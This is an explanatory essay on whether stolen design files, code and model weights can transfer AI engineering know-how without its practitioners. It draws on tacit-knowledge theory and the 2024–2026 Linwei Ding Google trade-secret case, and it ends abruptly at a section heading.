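# Whether stolen documents and code can transfer AI engineering know-how without its practitioners

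## What know-how is, and what a stolen file can hold

Know-how is the ability to make something work, as distinct from having a description of it. Economists, sociologists and historians have studied for decades how it passes from one organization to another, mostly in manufacturing, laboratory science and nuclear weapons. The same issue arose for artificial intelligence (AI) in March 2024, when the US indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on charges of taking design files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers. A company or state that tries to use such files (the "receiver") has a great deal of accurate, detailed information but none of the people who wrote it. How much the receiver can do with the files depends on which kinds of knowledge the work needs and which of those a file can hold.

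### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone has set down in words, diagrams, numbers or code, so that others can copy it without its author. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied how nuclear weapons designers learn their trade, define "explicit" knowledge in nearly the same way, as knowledge that people can store and transfer by impersonal means, such as computer files (quoted in Carrigan 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*). Tacit knowledge is the rest, which its holders have not written down or cannot write down. People usually acquire it through practice and personal contact.

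The term "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, even if her theory of how she does it is wrong. A medical student who has learned every symptom from the textbook still has to learn to recognize the disease at the bedside. Polanyi went further than most later users of the term, arguing that any written statement needs a reader who understands it, and that the statement does not contain this understanding. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, applies the point to ordinary work, where people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret codified instructions and adapt them to real conditions.

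If Polanyi is right, no stolen document is complete for every reader, but that doesn't establish how large the gap is between the document and the ability. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treat tacitness as a matter of degree. They observe that words convey algebra better than carpentry, and carpentry better than gymnastics. Incentives also affect how much people manage to convey in words. In a few emergencies, people on the ground have talked someone without a pilot's skills through landing a small plane by radio.

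The sociologist Harry Collins, who began with a study of how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, thought that the single word "tacit" covered three different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates them:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. A friend lends out her flat and forgets to mention that the key turns only if you pull the door towards you.
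- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group or a society, and people pick it up by living in it. The rules of a language are Collins's standard example. Riding a bicycle in traffic is another, because it takes a sense of what drivers and other cyclists expect.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins explains that relational knowledge stays unspoken because people sometimes keep secrets and sometimes don't realize what the other person needs to hear. He thinks that people can in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words, but that nobody can foresee a way to do so for collective knowledge. The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to anyone who lacks them, since the remedy always seems to be time with somebody who knows. This makes historical cases hard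 to interpret. When a receiver struggles with stolen plans and then succeeds after hiring an engineer, the engineer may have supplied ten years of judgement or just one remark that the plans left out.

Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers had plenty of information on how to build centrifuges, yet a significant number of their machines went out of balance and disintegrated. The technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat are enough to wreck a rotor that spins at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. A single remark, such as a line in a manual about fabric gloves, would have prevented the failures. The engineers worked out the cause themselves, after losing some centrifuges and probably weeks of work.

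The line between tacit and codified knowledge also moves. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Dennis writes that each laboratory using the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine. Language models may move the line again. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that such models can draw out tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour and help pass it to novices. Collins and a co-author, Thorne, are more sceptical, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026). They argue that scientists learn to judge which papers to take seriously by talking in small, closed groups, and that language models cannot at present reach that talk. Both claims could be true, since decisions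 leave a record more often than conversations do.

### What a group knows

Much engineering knowledge belongs to teams. An organizational routine is a settled way for a group to do its work that no single member fully knows. Nelson and Winter propose that organizations "remember by doing". Each member has a repertoire of tasks and treats each incoming message, such as an order, a gauge reading or a half-finished part arriving on the line, as a signal to perform one of them. A rigger's hand signal for "down a little more" is useless without a crane operator who can read it. Even in written messages, phrases like "promptly" or "too hot" have meanings particular to the workplace. Nelson and Winter conclude that blueprints are only a small part of what an organization must remember to produce anything.

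Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter (2005), in *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change*, distinguish the part of a routine that resembles a recipe from the way people divide and coordinate the work. In an AI company, the recipe might be a script that restarts a job after a chip fails. The division of work covers who watches the alarms at night, who may throw away a day of computation, and whom the others believe when the numbers look odd. A file can easily hold the script and the rota, but it is unlikely to record why people trust a colleague.

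A firm that opens a second plant can use the first as a template. It sends experienced people across, and when something goes wrong at the new plant, they go back and check the original. An outside imitator usually can't do this. Even with the right equipment, the work can go badly. Nelson and Winter quote Polanyi's recollection of an imported machine for blowing lamp bulbs that failed for a whole year in Hungary to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany.

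But they do not conclude that imitation generally fails. An imitator may be able to copy a new combination of standard parts by taking the product apart, or even from rumours about it. At the other extreme, a firm that depends on a lot of knowledge peculiar to it may have trouble copying its own work. In the many cases in between, imitators hire away key employees, collect whatever clues they can, and solve the rest on their own. They only need something that works about as well as the original. Stolen source code fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is part of the original rather than just a clue, and a receiver who hits a problem can go back to it as often as necessary.

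How useful a stolen file is when the receiver goes back to it depends on who is reading. Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. The term comes from Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which argues that this ability depends largely on what the organization already knows. In one of its examples, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP, a different language, much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first. The paper also cites research in which firms that did their own research and development made better use of outside information. Cohen and Levinthal do not think one brilliant hire is enough, because an expert can translate outside knowledge for colleagues only if the colleagues know enough to follow, so the capacity lies in the links between people.

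A recent computer science paper puts this dependence on the reader into its definition of tacit knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, consider an AI system that tries to rebuild the code behind a research paper, and list the decisions it has to get right. They then imagine four growing piles of material:

- R0 holds the paper alone.
- R1 adds the papers it cites, with their code.
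- R2 adds the logs, error messages and scores from attempts to run the rebuilt code.
- R3 adds a broad collection of similar projects and the results of running them.

A decision counts as tacit if the reader cannot settle it from R0 but can from R3. Li and colleagues borrow labels from Collins and call a tacit decision relational if R1 settles it, somatic if it needs R2, and collective if it needs R3. They use the labels loosely, since nothing bodily happens in R2 and Collins expects that no set of documents can settle what he calls collective. The definition covers only recoverable knowledge, because it excludes anything the reader cannot settle even with R3. It is still helpful for thinking about theft, because whether a decision is tacit depends on the reader and on the material available. Someone who steals the code starts with many decisions settled that a reader of the paper has to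 work out.

### What an AI engineering organization makes

AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips built or used for AI computation that perform many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Google designs its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A cluster is thousands of accelerators wired together and run by shared software as one machine. The wiring matters because the chips must keep exchanging partial results. This dependence also means that one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

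The shared software assigns jobs to chips, splits each job among them, moves the data, detects faults and saves copies of the work so that a crash does not destroy it. The organization uses this software to carry out training runs. In a large run, the cluster processes a huge body of data for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without knowing how its makers trained it.

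### The files a thief could take

Each stage of this work produces files, and some are much more immediately useful to a recipient than others.

| Kind of file | What it holds | What the receiver can do at once |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | The structure of a chip or cluster, often with reasons for the choices | See which approach a leading company settled on, and plan parts, staff and budget around it |
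| Source code | The programs that operate chips, run the cluster and train models | Read the exact method, and run the code wherever the hardware and supporting software match |
| Configuration files | Settings for the network, the software and the training run | Start from values that worked, and skip much of the search for them |
| Experiment records | Results of past trials, including failures | Drop approaches that failed for someone else |
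| Incident reports | Accounts of breakdowns, their causes and the repairs | Diagnose the same faults sooner, or guard against them in advance |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Run the model, given enough accelerators and the code for its structure, and adapt it by further training |

Most of these are much less useful without other resources. A chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip. Code that one company wrote for its own accelerators may call on dozens of internal services that the thief didn't take. Experiment records and incident reports put some of a team's experience into writing. They contain negative knowledge, or knowledge of what people tried that didn't work, which an outsider would otherwise have to learn by repeating the failures. But engineers write incident reports for colleagues, in the team's own shorthand, and an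 outsider may need a week to understand a sentence that is obvious inside the company.

With the other files, the receiver still has to build something, but weights are the finished product, and a copy performs exactly as the original does. Weights are also hard to classify as tacit or codified knowledge, because they are numbers in a file and easy to copy, yet nobody can tell from reading them how the model does what it does. Nelson and Winter noted in 1982 that a complex machine can embody something like tacit knowledge, because it does the job although nobody can explain how. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues on philosophical grounds that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in one technical sense of the term.

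A theft of weights can transfer all of a model's ability but very little of its makers'. The weights do not contain the training data, the code, the failed runs or the repairs that kept the cluster going. A receiver who wants to build a better model has to get those elsewhere. If the stolen model is good at programming, it may help the receiver's engineers, so the two kinds of ability are not entirely separate. But the engineers still have to know what to build with it.

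### How to measure what a theft is worth

Stolen files are better judged by how much time and money they save, compared with working from public sources and with hiring the engineers, than by whether a receiver can build something from them. A determined receiver with enough money often succeeds eventually. Dennis, writing about nuclear weapons, judges that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme. It makes early failures more common, raises the cost and lengthens the work.

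Take one receiver and one goal, say a working cluster of a given size. Let P be the time the receiver would need with public sources only, F the time with the stolen files added, and H the time with some of the original engineers on the payroll and no files. The files save P − F. Their value relative to the people is

(P − F) / (P − H)

If the receiver would need 36 months from public sources, 24 with the files and 18 with the engineers, the files save 12 months, two-thirds of what the engineers would have saved. The same calculation works for money. The ratio can exceed one, because files can hold a million lines of code and no engineer can remember that many. Where companies and universities publish a lot, the receiver needs less time from public sources, so even a complete set of files may save only a few months. For any receiver, historical records provide at most one of the three numbers,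 and somebody has to estimate the others.

There are three main views on how much of frontier AI engineering a thief can steal in files. The first is that the files contain most of it, because an unusual amount of AI engineering is already written down, much of it as code that runs. The second is that most of it is held by the people, because the files leave out the judgement and routines needed to make them work. The third is that it depends on the receiver, because the same files can save years for an organization that nearly has the ability already but almost no time for one that does not.

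## The Google case: what was taken and what came of it

Linwei Ding spent about a year copying documents on Google's AI chips and clusters while he looked first for a job and then for investors in China. When the FBI searched his house in January 2024, his own Chinese company was a few months old and had three employees. Prosecutors never showed that anyone there had used the documents, so the case cannot settle which of the three views is right. But the court record describes in unusual detail what an engineer chose to copy and what Chinese employers and investors wanted from him. Experts also argued in court over how much the documents were worth to someone outside Google.

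### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres, including programs that make GPUs run AI jobs efficiently, so he had permission to read internal documents on both hardware and software. The Wire China, in a long account of the trial, describes him as a diligent note-taker from his first day. He kept his work notes in the same application as a summary of a self-help book.

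The copying took little skill. Ding opened a page on Google's intranet, pasted the text or a screenshot into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the note into a PDF and uploaded it to a personal Google Cloud account. He did this intermittently from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Google's monitoring software relied partly on labels inside a document, such as the author's identifier or the folder it came from. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that pasting removed those labels. Without them, a later reader couldn't easily tell whether a design was current or which other documents it depended on, though Ding might have remembered.

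The charges grew over the following year. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), filed in March, a grand jury charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets:

- design specifications for version 4 of the TPU
- design specifications for version 6 of the TPU
- hardware, software and performance specifications for Google's GPU systems
- the software design of the Cluster Management System, the program that decides which chips do which job

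At that point the government cited more than 500 confidential files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), filed in February, put the figure at more than 1,000 and sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. The grand jury brought fourteen counts, charging each category once as theft of trade secrets and once as economic espionage, which is theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government.

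In these categories, an instruction set is the list of operations a chip can carry out, and a protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data. Google's "SmartNIC" is a network card that takes over networking tasks from a server's main processor. The grand jury described each category in only one sentence, so any account of what an engineer could learn from it is partly inference.

| Category | What the documents cover | What they would tell an engineer |
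|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets, protocols and internal specifications for the four main parts of the TPU | Which operations the chip performs, how it reaches its memory and how it exchanges data with other chips |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | How Google combines TPUs into machines and larger systems, and how well they perform |
| 3 | Design of the TPU software | How to manage the work inside a chip, pass data between chips and assign groups of chips to jobs |
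| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | How to house, power, cool and connect thousands of GPUs bought from another company |
| 5 | Design of the GPU software | How to make the GPUs communicate, and how to share them out among jobs |
| 6 | Specifications for a chip component on the SmartNIC | How to build hardware that moves data quickly across a large network |
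| 7 | Design of the SmartNIC software | How to use that hardware in AI clusters and cloud services |

These categories describe systems, and none consists of source code, model weights or incident reports, although the documents on "performance" and "operation" may well include some measurements and lessons from running the machines. A receiver would have had to write the programs again and have the chips made. The categories also differ in how much they depend on Google's own hardware. A company building a cluster of Nvidia GPUs could have used the documents on GPU machines and software as a guide. The TPU's instruction set is useful mainly to someone designing a rival chip, since a Chinese cluster would have run on other processors.

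The government's final count, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of those documents, about one in twelve, contained trade secrets. The Wire China puts these at 2,425 pages, about one page in six of the total. Press reports sometimes confuse the figures. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), for example, gives 14,000 as the number of files.

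The 1,150 documents beyond the 105 that mattered legally could still have been useful to an engineer. A document that fails the legal test because some of its content is public, or because its owner did not guard it well, can still save a reader a week of work. A confidential document can also be useless. Ding's lawyers pointed out that one item labelled "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon.

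### The search for employers and investors

Ding began writing to a recruiter in China, Julian Li, in August 2020. From 2021 to early 2022 Li introduced him to six companies, with little success. Meituan, a large delivery company, thought he had too little experience in GPU research and development. After another interview, Li told him that the company's technical department had commented that Google's internal infrastructure was mostly self-developed, highly integrated and mature, so Google employees "may not be well adapted" when they moved elsewhere.

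This is one company's reason for hesitating over one candidate, relayed by a recruiter, so it is weak evidence. It is still useful because the people who gave it had no stake in any later argument about stolen files. The remark applies to documents as well as people. If an engineer's skill depends on internal tools that no other company has, a design document that assumes those tools will also be hard to use elsewhere. Of the three times defined earlier, the time needed with Google's engineers and the time needed with its files would then both be close to the time needed with public sources alone.

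One introduction, to Yuan Ye, led to a job. Yuan chaired Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security and encryption start-up funded in part by the payments company Ant Group. Ding spoke to him by video in May 2022, the month of the first uploads. In June, Yuan offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and Ding accepted while keeping his job at Google.

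In his written messages, Yuan mostly asked Ding to brief colleagues and recruit people. In August 2022 he asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's intranet. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that it was time to build a team and asked which core people Ding could bring in. These requests could lend some support to the view that know-how is tacit, but Yuan may simply have avoided asking for confidential documents in a chat that others might later read.

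By February 2023 the two men had a plan to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They hired a consultancy to raise 5 to 8 million dollars, and in April they met three well-known investment firms, none of which invested. Sinovation Ventures accepted that there was demand for the product, but said that "many technical points still weren't covered" and that it needed more detail on the implementation to judge whether the plan was feasible.

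Most of the copying was over by then, so Ding could have looked up a great deal of implementation detail. Perhaps he didn't read the files, or he read them and was afraid to show investors what was in them. It's also possible that the files did not contain what Sinovation wanted to know, which was how this team would build the system in China with the chips it could get. But Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman said in her closing argument that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical details, Bloomberg Government reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). If she was right about his motive, Ding believed that the documents could supply the missing details, but his belief doesn't show that they could.

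Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023 and applied in May to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme modelled on the American incubator Y Combinator. MiraclePlus asked for a video of the product. According to prosecutors, Ding sent one explaining technology that Google had built. He also listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference, with an email address that prosecutors say Ding had set up himself.

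Ding's new company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, proposed to build its own cluster management system. He incorporated it in October 2023 and hired two full-time employees and one part-time employee, who helped with finances and marketing material. In November he signed seven percent of the company over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for investment. MiraclePlus's standard terms were $300,000 for a stake that size. Ding also told the programme's founder that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan and provide computing power if the founder took part in some form.

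On 24 November Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. One slide described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of accelerators. Five days later he sent his colleagues a document stating that Zhisuan had experience with Google's platform and only needed to "replicate and upgrade" it before developing a version suited to conditions in China. Prosecutors later quoted "replicate and upgrade" more than any other phrase.

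In these pitches, Ding told investors that he had led work at Google and could do it again. He did not mention the stolen documents. The investors who backed him were paying for what they took to be a rare practitioner. They may have overpaid, since The Wire China describes him as a mid-level software engineer at Google, but they could have overestimated Ding and still been right that engineers matter.

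### What the experts claimed about the files

The trial opened in San Francisco on 12 January 2026. Both sides called experts to testify about how far someone could get with the 105 documents.

Priedeman told the jury that the government's experts had testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. She said Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars building its own. Steve Novak, a defence expert who had also reviewed the 105 documents, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the whole system, or even parts of it.

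These two claims are largely compatible. The government's experts were talking about time saved, and Novak was talking about whether the documents were sufficient. Suppose a receiver would need eight years to design and build a cluster like Google's from public sources, but five years with the documents. The documents would let it skip a large part of the design process, but they would be far from sufficient, since it would still have five years of work to do.

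They do conflict over parts of the system. Novak thought that nobody could replicate even those "in any fashion", which seems too strong if the receiver is well equipped. Engineers routinely build components to a written specification, and some of the stolen documents were specifications for a component. He could be right if the documents were too fragmentary to build from, with references to others that Ding had not copied. That depends on their contents, which the jury saw but the public has not seen. The government's claim also has a weakness, because nobody put a number on "huge parts".

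Lora Krsulich, one of Ding's lawyers, made a third argument, comparing the documents to a single piece of a complicated puzzle. She told the jury that what Google does is not valuable simply because someone knows it, and that the value comes from the billions of dollars Google has put into infrastructure. The comparison understates the scope of the 2,425 pages, which range from the inside of a chip to the software for thousands of them. But she had a reasonable point that the value of such documents depends on what else their holder has. They are worth most to someone who already has nearly everything else. This supports the view that everything depends on the receiver, but it helps the defence less, since a rival with its own clusters might pay well for the information it lacks.

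The defence also argued that much of the material was hardly secret. More than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the documents, some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of their content had already appeared in Google's patents. Google's engineers have also published papers on their TPU clusters. Publication reduces the value of a theft because it shortens the time a competitor needs without the stolen files. The number of people with access inside Google doesn't affect that value, because Zhisuan was outside the company.

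### Confidential documents and general skill

Under US law, a trade secret must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable measures to protect it. Employees who leave a company may not take its trade secrets, but they may use the general skill and experience of their trade for a competitor. Casey Boome, another prosecutor, told the jury that it is not a crime to leave Google and start a business, in China or anywhere else.

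Ding drew this distinction himself in August 2022, when Yuan asked him to talk to Rongshu's staff about Google's intranet. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in Beijing, and Yuan asked whether there were any confidentiality requirements. Ding answered, in the court's translation, "The documents related to it are subject to such requirements, but knowledge is not". He added that this held after one had left the job.

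He was right about the documents. Google's employment agreement required him to hold confidential information in strict confidence and forbade him to keep any copies when he left. He was only half right about knowledge, because federal law protects a trade secret whether or not anyone has written it down. An engineer who memorizes the layout of an unreleased chip and draws it for a competitor can break the law without taking any files. The engineer may freely take the ability to look at a layout and see what is wrong with it. In practice, that ability is hard to separate from the secrets, since much of an engineer's judgement consists of remembered details.

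So the legal distinction is different from the one between codified and tacit knowledge. Trade secret law can cover a fact that exists only in somebody's head, and it doesn't cover a general lesson that somebody has written down, such as Ding's note to himself to communicate rather than criticize. But employees can legally take most tacit knowledge with them, because a company can hardly claim as its secret something that it cannot state. If know-how does stay mostly with people, Ding was free to take the more valuable part. He would probably have committed no crime if he had left in 2022 without any documents and spent the next year teaching Rongshu's programmers in general terms how to run a large cluster.

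Ding evidently did not think his memory was enough. His lawyers said the copies were personal notes, meant to help him remember the work he had done. On the day of the search, he told FBI agents that he took the notes only for his career. (The judge kept this interview out of the trial because the agents had not read Ding his rights.) Boome said instead that Ding wanted more from his career than his own knowledge or skill could provide. On either account, a man who had done some of this work for three years wanted several thousand pages of documents to supplement his experience. This is modest evidence that practitioners also depend on documents, and that an engineer who moves without them loses something.

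### Verdict, partial acquittal and sanctions

On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts. It was the first conviction on charges of AI-related economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. To convict, the jury had to find that the documents contained trade secrets, which have value because they are secret, but not that anyone could build a supercomputer from them.

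The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled in 2025 that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported. But it does require the thief to have intended or known that a foreign government would benefit. The timing was a problem for the prosecution because Ding made the uploads at issue between May 2022 and April 2023, while the evidence of his dealings with state-controlled bodies came from the following autumn. Prosecutors pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own laptop. At a hearing in May, Chhabria doubted that moving already stolen files to a different medium could count as stealing them.

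On 29 June the judge refused to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had uploaded the secrets to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the trial had produced no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The judge found that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped to make money from the Chinese government. The ruling also describes the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After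 IP Theft Trial*.

That description bears on the usefulness of what Ding took as well as on his intent. The Cold War programmes that collected foreign technology had specialists who decided what to ask for and engineers who waited for the results. Ding chose the documents himself from whatever he could open at work, and no laboratory had sent him a list of questions. A better organized thief with the same access would probably have taken a more useful collection.

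On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000.

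On 19 October the State Department then announced sanctions on five Chinese entities under a 2022 law against the theft of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan and four firms that share the Chinese name of MiraclePlus, Qiji Chuangtan. Rongshu is not on the list. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reports that the order against one of the MiraclePlus funds blocks its property, forbids nearly all transactions with it and restricts loans from US banks. These restrictions are severe for an investment fund. Beijing expressed strong opposition, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

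In explaining the sanctions, the State Department cited Zhisuan's seed money from MiraclePlus and Ding's claim that the company could replicate Google's technology. These facts show how he financed and marketed the company, but they are not evidence that anyone built something from the files. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

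### Why the case did not test the files

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged trade secrets to anyone, or that he reopened the notes after uploading them to his personal account. The December 2023 download shows that he wanted to keep the files, but it came after the pitch in Beijing, and the FBI had his devices a few weeks later. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that Ding never looked at the files, and he could have read a note before uploading it. But no stolen page is known to have helped anyone at Zhisuan solve a problem.

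Even if Zhisuan had built a working system, it would have been hard to tell whether the company succeeded because of the files or because of what Ding already knew. He had spent years on software for Google's GPU clusters, and he could have explained an obscure passage to his staff or noticed a missing step. The same problem arises in Waymo v. Uber, where an engineer and the files he had taken went to the same company. In Ding's case the problem is greatest for the GPU software, which was his own job. He had also worked with TPUs, but a software engineer is less likely to have known the internals of the chip or the network card in depth, so he might have depended on the documents for those parts nearly as much as a stranger would.

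If Zhisuan had failed, the failure would have been equally hard to interpret. The company had three employees besides its founder, one of whom worked part-time on finances and marketing. Its likely funding from MiraclePlus was $300,000. Ten thousand accelerators would cost $100 million at $10,000 each, well below the 2023 price of a leading Nvidia chip, and the US had restricted exports of the best ones to China in October 2022. Zhisuan didn't have to own a cluster to sell cluster software, and Ding was looking for partners to supply the machines. But it did need long access to a large cluster, since many faults appear only when thousands of chips run together. Without that access, Zhisuan could have failed even with a complete set of Google's documents, and very possibly even if it also had a dozen of Google's engineers.

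A fairer test would have needed a recipient that already had engineers and machines. Zhisuan listed one such company, the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon, as a prospective customer. Sugon's engineers could have compared Google's designs with their own and picked out what they lacked, with or without Ding's help. Nothing revealed at the trial suggests that they saw any of the designs.

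## The view that documents and code carry most of what matters

In June 2024, three months after Ding's indictment, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length argument that AI would soon match people at most intellectual work (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). He cited Ding's theft as probably one of many. In the chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he described what Ding had taken as "key AI code", although the charges list design documents and specifications.

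Aschenbrenner distinguished model weights from "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind the models, and thought the secrets were the more urgent problem. He wrote that the weights of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, would do little for China without those secrets, but that the weights of a future model that could do AI research by itself would let a thief catch up at once.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, concentrates on weights, which developers produce with large investments in data, algorithms and computation. Whoever steals the weights gets the "crown jewels" without paying for any of that. RAND later extended the work to methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, where Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define an "algorithmic insight" as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially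 improves AI systems. They think stealing such insights could save a rival years.

The twenty experts consulted worried most about human sources, such as employees who say too much at a conference. A secret that an employee can give away in conversation isn't tacit, and a spy who overhears it can write it down, so this worry doesn't show that know-how stays with people. The strongest version of the view that documents and code carry most of what matters is therefore that most of what matters in AI engineering fits into words, numbers and code, whether a thief gets it from a file or from a careless remark.

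### Code that runs without its authors

Instructions for building a centrifuge can omit the need for gloves, but a computer program won't run unless it specifies every operation. The people who build a frontier model do most of their work in software, so their code includes even the default settings that an engineer copied years ago and no longer thinks about. It therefore captures much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, the things people could say but don't, without anyone trying to record it.

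Polanyi's point that every text needs a reader who understands it is also somewhat weaker for code, since a computer carries out instructions without understanding them. With the same programs, data and machines, a stranger should get nearly the same result as the authors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights are the extreme case, since using them takes no research at all.

A large company's code depends on other internal programs, such as its job scheduler, which the thief may not have taken. A receiver who has the training program but not the scheduler must work out from the training program what the scheduler did, then write a replacement. Some of what happens in a training run also isn't in the code, such as an engineer's decision to stop the run and go back to the previous day's saved copy of the model.

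This objection is strong if the thief expects to run the stolen code unchanged, but weaker if the thief has programmers who can read it, find public software for some of the missing parts and rewrite the rest. AI has reduced the work this takes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year, but that programmers would still have to decide on the overall design and on how the code would work with other code. Stolen code already contains many of those decisions, so it gives a recipient with good AI tools much of what the tools can't supply.

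### Ideas short enough to say aloud

At the same event, Amodei said of AI companies' algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. Aschenbrenner made the same point with a comparison to trading firms. Several people had told him they could tell a competitor enough in an hour's conversation to wipe out their firm's advantage.

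Supporters of this view reason that an advance in AI is much harder to find than to describe. One example is gradient clipping, a technique that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list. During training, a program repeatedly calculates how to change each of the model's weights. Occasionally the calculated change is so large that applying it once can ruin the model. Clipping limits the size of the change. It takes about a line of code, and an engineer who has seen a training run collapse needs only a sentence of explanation to use it. A recipient with its own cluster, data and staff already has everything else needed to apply the technique.

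Aschenbrenner valued the secrets at ten to a hundred times the receiver's computing power. He assumed that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a similar figure of about three times a year for language models from 2012 to 2023. On his assumption, a receiver who would otherwise be t years behind in its methods saves a factor of

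10^(0.5 × t)

This gives a factor of 10 for a lag of two years, 100 for four years, and only 1.8 for six months. So Aschenbrenner's estimate depends on American companies being two to four years ahead of a rival that has to find the methods itself.

Amodei's remarks on the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest that the lag was short by early 2025. He called it the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies. If DeepSeek found them on its own, the secrets were worth much less than a factor of ten to a company of that quality. If it got some of them through leaks, its success is evidence for Aschenbrenner's view. Amodei didn't say which he thought had happened. Even the lower figure, a factor of 1.8, would save $800 million on a $1.8 billion training run.

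A short description can also leave out the conditions under which an idea works. The ceiling in gradient clipping slows training if it is too low and gives no protection if it is too high. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text passes through only some parts of the model. They write that it can improve quality for a given amount of computation "in some regimes", and a receiver who has heard only the idea has to find out which ones. Some ideas look useless in small tests and help only in a very large run, which a small company can't afford and a cautious one won't risk because of a rumour.

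The famous examples make transfer look easier than it may be. Google's researchers published the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a paper with a full description and test results. Experts at RAND's workshop thought the idea could have leaked in a casual conversation at a party, but nobody knows how far a competitor would have got with one overheard sentence, or whether it would have picked that sentence out from all the other ideas going around at the time. Files are better than gossip in this respect because a configuration file gives the settings, and the experiment records show whether the idea worked and at what size.

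### The value of knowing what failed

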